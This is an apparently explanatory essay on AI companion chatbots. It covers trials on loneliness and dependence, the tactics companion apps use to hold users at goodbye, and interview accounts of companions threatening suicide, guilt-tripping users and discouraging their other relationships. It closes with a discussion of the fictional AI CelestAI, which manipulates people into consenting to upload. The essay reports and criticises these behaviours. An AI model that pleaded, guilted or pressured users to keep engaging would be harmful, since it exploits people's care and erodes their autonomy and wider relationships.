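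Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a chatbot's memory affects the way people see it. In a month-long trial with 2,028 British adults, they randomly chose whose chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. People noticed when a chatbot had memory and saw it as slightly more like a friend (by 3 points out of 100), but they liked it no better. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warmer chatbot rated it 13 points more personalised, so some of the feeling of being known seems to come from a warm tone.

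A companion can also seem to need Marta. Some companions start conversations by asking "Are you mad at me?" De Freitas argues that such remarks appeal to people's urge to care for anyone who seems distressed. Marta might then keep talking out of a sense of responsibility, even on evenings when she wants no comfort herself. He suspects that older people who have lost relatives or pets are especially susceptible. His idea that people give chatbots care they would otherwise give each other is still a hypothesis. Companies also use such appeals to stop users from leaving.

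### Relief after a conversation

AI companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people online and had them spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI that posed as a human. Participants rated their loneliness before and after. The companion reduced it about as much as the other participant did, and more than YouTube did. People had expected less relief than they got.

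The researchers excluded about half the participants, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the order of the survey. This left 54 people with the companion and 46 with a human partner, though the results held when the researchers included everyone. The human partner was a stranger whom the researchers had paid to take part, so the comparison doesn't show that 15 minutes with a chatbot is as good as 15 minutes with an old friend.

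In a further experiment, the companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week of daily use. De Freitas later noted that these benefits don't accumulate from one session to the next. Many conversations with friends also bring only brief relief, but repeated conversations with a friend can build the lasting concern for each other that Baumeister and Leary thought people need. Marta may then feel less lonely even on evenings when she and her friend don't talk.

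De Freitas also describes a trial by Li and colleagues in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The trial may have favored the humans, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. However, the meeting reflects a real difference between people and chatbots, since a chatbot can't meet anyone in person.

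### Average effects over several weeks

Over several weeks, the average effects on loneliness are small or absent. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, then randomly assigned 183 Americans and others recruited online to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 people who finished the 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, family and belonging), or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

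With about 78 people in each group, the trial would miss a real difference of a third of a standard deviation roughly half the time. It is good evidence against a large change in either direction, but not against a modest one.

One difference was that after a week, people using Replika had a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than people playing word games (an average of 1.95 versus 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5). The gap was similar after two weeks and gone after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people, but participants weren't asked whose company they wanted, so some may have wanted to talk to Replika.

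The trial's Replika users didn't get hooked on it either. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. But these people had been paid to try a companion, and people who seek one out may respond differently.

De Freitas cites a six-week study of students with a more favourable result. Those who used a companion designed for wellbeing became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. Comparing a companion with word games is a stricter test than comparing it with nothing, because people may feel better just from having something new to do.

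Fang and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, ran a larger trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays.

### What heavy use does and doesn't show

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28.

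Participants who talked to the chatbot longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less with people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This correlation doesn't show which caused which. If a participant's boyfriend left her in the second week, she might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day wouldn't account for that.

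The differences between randomly assigned groups were much less alarming. Loneliness scores ran from 1 to 4 and dependence scores from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |

Few people would notice changes this small. The researchers also adjusted for time spent, which itself depended on the assignment, so the changes aren't purely effects of the assignment. People talked for 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 by text. The advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among people who talked for longer.

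Users' own impressions of benefit also call for caution. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family, but they scored no better on the social-health scale. They may have noticed a real improvement that the scale did not detect, or people who like a chatbot may credit it for other things that go well.

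### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. A smoker, for example, can crave cigarettes she hardly enjoys any more. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with chatbots that seek a relationship with the user.

Researchers made five versions of a language model using a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers. They added it to the model's internal activity or subtracted it, at varying strengths. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user. The cold ones were formal and distant. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their own life or about British politics.

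The table compares results for people who had a warm version with results for those who had a cold one. The results are either averages over the month or measurements at its end.

| Outcome | Effect of a warm version |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
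| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions. People also felt less and less understood.

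Wanting rose while liking fell, but the result is milder than a comparison with cigarettes suggests. The warm versions remained more engaging than the cold ones to the end. Sadness increased with both the warm and cold versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness is normal when anything pleasant ends.

Kirk and colleagues also gave people the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% took it. On average, people with warm versions were no more likely to do so than people with cold ones. After a month of use, participants were twice as likely to take the option as a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the month-long and one-time groups.

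The effect on people's wish for AI companionship is better evidence of a preference shift. The researchers randomly chose who got a warm chatbot, asked about this wish before and after, and found a difference. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. People may have discovered that they enjoy talking to a friendly chatbot, much as someone can discover that she enjoys choirs, though the choir would probably do more for her health. A month with a warm chatbot improved neither emotional nor social health compared with a cold one, and talking about personal matters left people's emotional health slightly worse than talking about politics did.

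Averages could hide people who fare worse. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by whether their wanting and liking of the chatbot had gone up or down, and found that 23% wanted it more while liking it less. They estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one adds one person to this group. For people who also talk about their feelings, it takes only 11. The group may include some people who changed very little, because every participant was placed in one of the four.

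Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unmodified model to that peak. Companies may be approaching it unintentionally, because they often train models on people's reactions to short conversations, when warmth impresses people most.

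### Whether a chatbot can be a friend

Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with technology at MIT for decades, argues that AI companions offer the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship. They can act out empathy but don't care about anyone. She also worries that people who get used to them will expect less from one another.

Marta knows that she is talking to software, so if this is deception, it is an odd kind. But knowing may not stop her from sensing a mind behind the fluent text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this impression to seeing a face in a cloud, which people go on seeing although they know it is only a cloud. Beliefs can change as well. After a month with a warm chatbot, Kirk's participants scored 4.9 points higher on a scale of belief that AI really is conscious, though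 most still thought it wasn't.

Other critics start from Aristotle, who thought that the best friends are good people who love each other's character and help each other become better. A chatbot seems to lack the inner life, and the equality with its user, that such a friendship requires. The philosopher John Danaher replied in 2019 that people can judge whether their human friends meet these conditions only by how those friends behave. If a machine consistently behaved in the same ways, he argued, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend.

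Danaher is right that nobody can look inside a friend's head, but Marta has more than behaviour to go on. She knows that other people have bodies and needs like hers, so when they act concerned, she has reason to think they feel what she feels when she is concerned. A chatbot may sound concerned because people rated such replies more highly. This doesn't prove that nothing in it cares, but it makes the same words weaker evidence of caring.

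Munn and Weijers avoid the problem by requiring less of friendship. They point out that children who enjoy playing together are friends, and that few adults are virtuous enough to meet Aristotle's standard for friendship. They define friendship as a relationship in which rewarding interactions clearly outnumber unrewarding ones and the parties have positive intentions toward each other. Friends don't have to be equals, since people can be friends with their dogs. They don't need feelings either, because a positive intention means aiming at the other's good, and designers could give a machine that aim.

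Munn and Weijers cite users who have paid for the same chatbot for years as evidence that people find these relationships rewarding. This evidence is weak if people can keep wanting a chatbot they like less and less. Their requirement that a friend have good intentions is more useful. They say a con artist who befriends a victim to exploit her is no friend, even if he feels bad about it. By the same standard, a chatbot trained only to get more messages out of Marta isn't her friend, however much she enjoys it, because nothing in its training aims at her good. A chatbot trained to help her live well, including by sending her off to rehearsal, would have a better claim to being her friend.

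A chatbot that isn't a friend could still benefit someone who is housebound and has nobody to talk to. It would be harsh to deny her a pleasant conversation because the chatbot doesn't enjoy it too. But if she wants somebody to care about her, and the chatbot doesn't, it may make her content without giving her what she wants. Munn and Weijers accept that friendships with chatbots are valuable only insofar as they don't replace or deter more valuable ones.

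### Supporting other ties or displacing them

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the month-long trial, had earlier proposed the term "socioaffective alignment" with other colleagues. AI alignment usually means getting a system to act on people's goals. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) is about how a system should behave in a continuing relationship, where it and the user influence each other's behaviour and the user's preferences change. It raises the problems of weighing immediate against long-term wellbeing, protecting autonomy, and allowing for AI companionship without weakening people's bonds with each other.

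By this standard, a reply can be exactly what Marta asked for and still be part of a bad pattern. Comforting her when she is upset one Tuesday evening is kind, but if the chatbot comforts her every Tuesday and never mentions the colleague who lives nearby, she may get into the habit of not calling him.

The best evidence of displacement so far comes from Fang's trial. Shi and colleagues report that among participants assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% between the start and end of the trial, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Those who chose their own topics shifted less, and those assigned to impersonal topics hardly changed. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the conversations probably caused the difference.

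These are people's statements about whom they would talk to, and nobody checked whether they followed through. Shi and colleagues think the answers changed because people learned that AI was better at emotional support than they had expected. If those people are right about AI, some of them may have good reason to change their minds, especially if their relatives tend to lecture them when they share bad news.

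Other trials suggest that chatbots don't make people withdraw, at least at first. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which people who used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations became more attached to it but also came to enjoy spending time with other people more. Heavy reliance doesn't always do visible harm either. Nguyen and colleagues found behaviour associated with overreliance in 63.2% of 114 conversations donated by companion users, and signs of harm in 10.5%.

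But a month is too short to see friendships lapse. Friends can go four weeks without a serious conversation and still be close, though after two years the friendship may have faded. Shi and colleagues point out that confiding in people helps relationships form and deepen. When Marta tells the chatbot about her bad day, she may get all the comfort her sister could have given, but her sister doesn't learn about the day and has one less reason to talk about her own.

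Some chatbots encourage people to see others. In Fang's trial, about 23% of ChatGPT's typed replies mentioned the value of human connection and about 15% suggested a social activity, higher rates than in either voice version. Yet people who typed didn't socialise more than people who talked. A general suggestion to see friends may not help someone much if they have nobody to call, and the choir's address would probably help Marta more.

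## How companions keep people from leaving

If Marta closes the app to go to choir rehearsal, the chatbot can't send a message urging her to stay before she goes. But people often say goodbye to chatbots first, which lets the software respond before they leave.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, counted goodbyes in three sets of real conversations. Users of Cleverbot, a chatbot for casual conversation, said goodbye in 23% of their conversations. The figure was about 12% for Flourish, a wellbeing app, and about the same for participants in the researchers' earlier week-long experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. Each goodbye gives a company an opportunity to persuade the user to stay, so companies have the most opportunities with their most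 involved users.

### What six apps replied

The researchers then tested how six of the most downloaded companion apps reply to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a randomly chosen goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, starting each time with a new account or a fresh conversation, so the companion had almost no history with the user. Two of the researchers sorted the replies separately and agreed almost perfectly.

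They found six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to need the user or to be hurt | "I exist solely for you" | 21% |
| Demanding an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Offering something to stay for | An offer to show a selfie from that day | 16% |
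| Refusing to let the user go | "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The average for the first five is 37.4%, or 31.2% with Flourish included. Some summaries give 43% instead, which seems to come from an earlier version of the paper. The latest version still says "nearly half" in its closing discussion, probably by oversight. Later reports are consistent with 37.4%. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gives "more than 37 percent" and quotes De Freitas saying that the team had expected far less. De Freitas (2026),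 in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk with the same title as the paper, put it at over a third.

If people who use the five apps say goodbye as often as people did in the other data, between 4 and 9 of every hundred conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. This is an estimate, because none of the figures above measures that share directly. Someone who has long conversations every night would get many more of these replies than someone who uses an app occasionally.

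Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes some public good as well as profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that chatbots don't inevitably try to keep users from leaving, but it doesn't show that the other companies intended theirs to do so. The replies may have come from training, from instructions to the model or from the text it learned from, and De Freitas and colleagues don't determine which. Character.AI also lets users create characters, and some may be possessive because their creators wrote them that way for people who enjoy it.

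But Chai also offers a range of characters, and its rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's, so a company that hosts many characters probably still has a good deal of control over how they reply to goodbyes. The company also makes a choice if it knows about these replies and leaves them in place.

### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether such replies work, and published their plans for each in advance. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then chose one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of the tactics from the apps. The researchers tested every tactic except ignoring the goodbye. A button to end the conversation then appeared, but participants could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

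In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these replies, presented as coming from a fictional company's app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table comes from this experiment, and the other columns come from the first.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
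|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Needing the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Wanting to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The paper's claim that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement by up to 14 times is based on the number of messages, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60 when Jessie mentioned having one more thing to say. The time spent chatting differed by less than a minute and a half. The comparison may also overstate the tactic's power, because "take care" leaves people nothing to answer, while "one more thing" prompts them to ask what it is. An honest question might have kept them chatting too. And participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have been eager to leave.

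Participants also rated how they had felt right after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing. With every tactic, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, as would be expected if people sent a quick retort and left. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept anyone there. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation ended, so they may partly have been explaining their behavior to themselves in hindsight.

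The remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence about enjoyment. It tested only one hook, "one more thing," against a neutral goodbye. After a 15-minute chat, the hook raised people's curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100, while the enjoyment they expected from continuing stayed at about 57. The hook worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a strong bond.

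De Freitas and colleagues treat the lack of enjoyment as a sign that the tactic is manipulative. That seems hasty, because curiosity is a good reason to stay if there is something worth hearing. The problem is that Jessie gave this reply to everyone in the group, whether or not there was anything to add.

Many people also stayed to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after one of the manipulative replies. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were courteous about it. Even when Jessie grabbed them by the arm, 44% were courteous, and one offered to come back after eight that evening. About a third of that group objected, for instance by asking whether Jessie was threatening them.

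The tactics that annoy people most differ from those that keep them longest. When a companion claimed to need its user or refused to let them go, people were more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. They were no more inclined to do either when it said "one more thing", although they rated this as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that compared replies for engagement and then checked for complaints would probably keep using "one more thing".

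### People in longer relationships

Two studies from September 2026 describe people who had used their chatbots for much longer than 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some participants used companion apps, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

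One woman's companion on Character.AI told her what not to wear to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her so much that she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. The companion was based on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know. That may explain the threat, but it doesn't excuse the company whose product made it.

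Other companions appealed to their users' sympathy. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. Another companion repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved him, and didn't accept her answer when she swore that she did.

Some companions also commented on the people around their users. When one woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and that he would stand by her even if others didn't understand her. While another woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent her notifications that asked why she was with someone else and claimed that the companion could be better. She had already started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" when she talked to it, because it responded a little better to that.

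When the woman who wanted to go to the concert argued with her AI companion, it would block her. She would use up her free messages for the day winning it back, and then have to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users from leaving. Interviews can't establish that, because users see what a chatbot writes but not why. The paywall comes closest to showing it, since the company earns money from a quarrel whether or not anybody planned it. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online. Participants chose which excerpts to share, and people tend to remember dramatic exchanges. Not every companion discouraged users from seeing other people. One woman's Replika agreed that she should go out and talk to people, though it added that until then she always had it.

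The other study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), covers many more people in much less depth. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, filtered them by keyword, and used a language model to pick out posts that teenagers aged 13 to 17 had probably written. The model then extracted quotations, and the researchers kept the 17,053 that matched the original text exactly and grouped them by topic. They publish only paraphrases, which makes the posters harder to trace.

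One poster's AI character acted upset whenever the poster mentioned going away. Another poster felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, though the poster knew the chatbot wasn't real. A third kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. But one teenager practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the courage to confess to a crush.

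Nobody checked the posters' ages, and the study can't show how common any of this is. The keyword filter gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the researchers told the model to look especially for dependence. This selection will produce many unhappy posts even if most teenagers who use these apps are fine.

The accounts are still useful because they describe something the experiments could easily have missed. Guilt had no detectable effect on people who had just met Jessie, but it may have much more effect on someone who has talked to a companion every night for months. De Freitas and colleagues also consider this possible.

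### When the provider ends it

Companies also end these relationships. In 2023, Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, and users reacted with something like grief. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o off the standard menu. Some users who had become attached to GPT-4o's personality protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users but later retired it.

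Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase one poster who compared an update to an unwanted breakup. Another felt a character had died when an update changed its personality. Users recognised their companions by small things, such as favourite emojis and excited punctuation, so a companion could disappear while the account and the old conversations remained. Some people copied their conversations into a new account to carry on. One poster built a substitute for a platform because they couldn't stand waiting for access to return. Another expected a copy of the character on a different service wouldn't feel like the same companion.

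Grief of this kind shows how much a companion meant to someone, but the company may still have done nothing wrong. It may have good reasons to change a chatbot, for example because it flatters people or behaves sexually towards minors, and nobody can expect a product to stay the same for ever. But Replika advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares", so people who take up that offer have a better complaint about a sudden change than buyers of an ordinary product would. They could reasonably expect some notice, help with the transition and a copy of their conversations, all of which Namvarpour and colleagues discuss.

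When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, it spared some people the loss of a model they had become attached to. But it also charged them for access, and attached people are unlikely to look for alternatives.

### Attachment, habit and emotional dependence

Marta is attached to her companion if she turns to it for comfort and would miss that particular chatbot if it were gone. She has a habit if she opens the app at ten every evening without really deciding to. She is emotionally dependent on it if she finds it hard to cut down even though using it does her some harm. Attachment and habit can occur separately, since she could be fond of a chatbot she talks to once a month, or open an app every evening and hardly care if another replaced it.

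We can't tell which of these applies from the number of hours she spends on the app. One poster used a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Namvarpour and colleagues see the dependence in those losses rather than in how often the poster used the chatbot. The harm can be hard for others to notice. Another teenager did well in several difficult classes but took no pleasure in it, because they kept thinking about the chatbot while the teacher was talking.

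None of these conditions shows by itself that anyone has wronged the user. People become attached to dogs and old cars, and calling one's mother every Sunday is a good habit. Emotional dependence is bad for a person, but it isn't always someone's fault. For example, a widower may come to depend on a neighbour who only meant to be kind.

A company can also wrong people who are neither attached nor dependent. Participants who had talked with Jessie for five minutes stayed because it claimed to have something more to say. If this wronged them, the wrong was very small, since most lost only a minute or two.

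Dependence makes the same tactic more serious, because someone who already struggles to stop can lose a night's sleep or money she needs. The company's responsibility also depends on how she became dependent. It may bear little blame if the companion encouraged her to see friends and accepted every goodbye, but if the companion pleaded with her to stay each night when she said she was going to bed, the company helped cause the problem and profited from it. The companion's response when Marta tries to use it less is therefore better evidence of a wrong than her fondness for it.

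### Human friends protest too

A company could reply that people do the same. A good host says "You're leaving already?" when a guest gets up to go, and the guest might be a little hurt if the host didn't. It would be odd to forbid a chatbot from being that warm.

This argument is persuasive for the mildest tactic. People who read that line were no more inclined to quit the app or speak badly of it than people who read a neutral reply. Over half of those who kept writing after Jessie used it answered politely, as guests do. A companion that protests once and then says good night does little worse than a host, who usually stops protesting once the guest has found her coat.

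The stronger tactics look worse when we compare them with what friends do. If a friend threatened suicide whenever Marta left for a rehearsal, she would be frightened, and others would tell her to get help. Participants in the first experiment made this comparison too. One wrote on Reddit that Jessie reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if they left. Chen and Hiniker add that people in loving relationships don't end every turn with a question, and that they leave each other room for a life outside the relationship.

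Even a mild protest means less from a chatbot than from a friend. A friend who asks Marta to stay usually enjoys her company, but a chatbot that writes "I need you" is asking her to look after a need that probably doesn't exist. If the need did exist, the company's conduct would be no easier to defend, because it would have built something that suffers whenever a customer logs off.

A friend who keeps Marta talking also uses up her own evening, and she has to get up in the morning. A chatbot can protest at every goodbye, to millions of people, without getting tired. The company can also test different protests on its users and use whichever keeps them talking longest, which a host has too few guests to do.

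Friends sometimes have hidden motives too, but Marta can ask about them. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day without telling them that it had a goal for each conversation. Its persistent questions made some of them feel pushed. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted.

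If a friend admits that she kept Marta talking because she was lonely, Marta may well stay longer next time. But Jessie's "one more thing" would probably stop working if it were explained, because people who knew that Jessie gave everyone in their group the same reply would have little reason to wait for the rest.

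## Whether satisfaction and consent make it acceptable

A company could give up every tactic in the goodbye experiments and still change its users a great deal. Suppose the assistant that talked Marta out of wanting friends never pleaded with her or kept her waiting for "one more thing". It suggested something pleasant each evening, she said yes, and a year later she is content. The company could defend itself as follows:

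1. Marta is more satisfied than she would have been without the assistant.
2. She agreed to every step.
3. The assistant told her nothing false.
4. The change harmed nobody else.
5. Nobody does wrong by making a person better off with her agreement, without lying to her or harming anyone else.
6. So neither the assistant nor the company wronged anyone.

This argument is strong because similar reasoning justifies many things that nobody objects to. A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient agreed and will be better off. Critics also have to say who has a complaint. Marta doesn't, and anyone who complains on her behalf seems to claim to know her interests better than she does.

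If an AI changes what Marta wants without her agreement, the company can't excuse this just by showing that it did her no harm. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein illustrates why by imagining that he lets himself into someone's house while she is out and naps in her bed. He brings his own sheets, breaks nothing and leaves no trace. She is no worse off, but he has wronged her because he used her bed without asking.

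### Two theories of being better off

The defence assumes that if Marta is more satisfied, she is better off. Two theories of welfare support this. Hedonists, such as Jeremy Bentham, hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If the assistant made Marta's evenings more pleasant without making anything else worse, then on this view it did her good. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she prefers, whether or not she enjoys it. Many economists like this theory because it leaves the judgement to the person herself. Marta now has everything she prefers, so she is doing well by this standard too.

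If Marta is happy only because she falsely believes that she has friends, a hedonist can count her happiness in full, while a preference theorist will point out that she wanted friends, not the belief that she had them. But either can approve of an assistant that removes her desire for friends.

Parfit describes an offer that challenges the idea of measuring how well a person's life goes by adding up her satisfied preferences. Someone offers to inject her with a drug that will make her wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful, and she will always have plenty, so she will satisfy a strong desire every day for the rest of her life. Few people would think this made her life better.

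One remedy is to count only global preferences, which concern a person's life as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the drug, however many desires the drug let them satisfy. Marta's wish to live among friends was also a global preference. But an assistant that changes what she wants from an evening may also change what she wants from her life, so this remedy has the same weakness as endorsement tests.

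The philosopher Christoph Fehige denies that creating a desire and then satisfying it does anyone any good. If we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman named Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red, we haven't done her a favour. Fehige thinks what matters is avoiding frustrated desires. His view explains why the drug does no good, but it supports the company's defence. Marta did have a frustrated desire, and the assistant got rid of it as surely as a new friend would have.

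A critic could instead say that friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, which philosophers call an objective-list theory. The critic could then deny that Marta is better off, but would also have to say that a happy hermit is wrong about his own life.

### CelestAI and Lars

*Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 work of *My Little Pony* fan fiction by a writer known as Iceman, is about an AI that satisfies people and has to get their consent. According to its TV Tropes page, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game from Hofvarpnir Studios, whose chief executive, Hanna, is an expert on AI. She builds CelestAI, an AI modelled on the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it one drive, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI then invents a way to upload people's minds. The process destroys the body, and the person wakes up as a pony in a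 simulated world called Equestria.

CelestAI needs people's consent to upload them and is not allowed to coerce them. But it is programmed to count saying the right words as consent, even if the person doesn't understand them or isn't in a fit state to decide. It also doesn't count as coercion to put people in situations where their own choices make them more likely to upload. For example, after a lonely young man named David has begun a romance with Butterscotch, a pony in the game, CelestAI works on him by telling him that attractive women chase bad boys.

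Lars works on the business side of the studio. He dislikes the plan to upload people, but accepts it for the money and because he can claim the credit. As more people leave for Equestria, his money becomes worthless. CelestAI gets him to visit one of its centres, where he gets drunk after a single virtual beer, apparently because CelestAI has injected him with alcohol. He then agrees to upload.

His first month as a pony is terrible. He learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy it, though he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the change. CelestAI stares at him, and he realises that it did. He asks for the change, and CelestAI makes him enjoy being a pony. He spends most of his time drinking and having sex in a private world with nearly a hundred mares to every stallion.

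In the end, almost everyone uploads. The last man on Earth dies without agreeing, and CelestAI turns the planet and then whole galaxies into computers to run Equestria. It destroys any aliens that don't meet its definition of human.

In his essay *MLP*, Gwern Branwen writes that the story split readers rather evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction, he writes, is that Equestria would be hell but still better than today's world. TV Tropes treats the hopeful readers as having missed the point, since the story is supposed to be cosmic horror.

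They have a case, though, because uploaded people are in perfect health and don't age. Many of the first to go are terminally ill, and one is a girl who ran away from an abusive mother. A commenter in *Friendship is Optimal*, a thread on a forum for another science-fiction series, thinks humanity was absurdly lucky, because most people survive as recognisable versions of themselves and get what they value. Other AIs in the story are much worse. CelestAI stops one just before it releases a plague that would force everyone's face into something like a smile. But even this commenter would want tighter rules on consent.

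CelestAI may also seem too far from real software to matter. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), posted in the voice of the story's author on the site that hosts the story, says that nothing anyone has built looks like CelestAI. According to the post, nobody gives a system a goal like satisfying values through friendship and ponies and then watches it decide to improve itself to pursue that goal better. The post adds that no system at the time was an agent, in the sense of having a goal that it plans everything around.

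That last claim has held up less well than the others, since ChatGPT's subscribers can now use agents. The point about goals still holds, but GPT-4o learned to flatter people without anyone giving it that goal, so a system doesn't need CelestAI's design to learn some of its methods. The story is also useful because CelestAI is capable enough to get people's agreement and make them happy, so readers who still object have to find some other reason.

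### Life in the machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believe that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse to use it, because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They want to actually do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and they want to be a certain kind of person.

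Equestria partly meets these objections. David has to learn magic from scratch, apparently because he values doing so, and what he learns works in the world he lives in, which he shares with other minds. Nozick also imagined a machine that would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. He was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. This is a better objection to CelestAI, which chooses the difficulties David faces and knows which of them he will overcome.

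Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a similar worry in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He says that people are happier when they steer their own lives, and that his most painful memories are of others acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better. He tentatively imagines a good superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules and then fades into the background. If he is right about happiness, even a hedonist has a reason to let people steer their own lives. But CelestAI could make David feel that he is steering while keeping control itself, and a hedonist would have reason to object only if this made David less happy.

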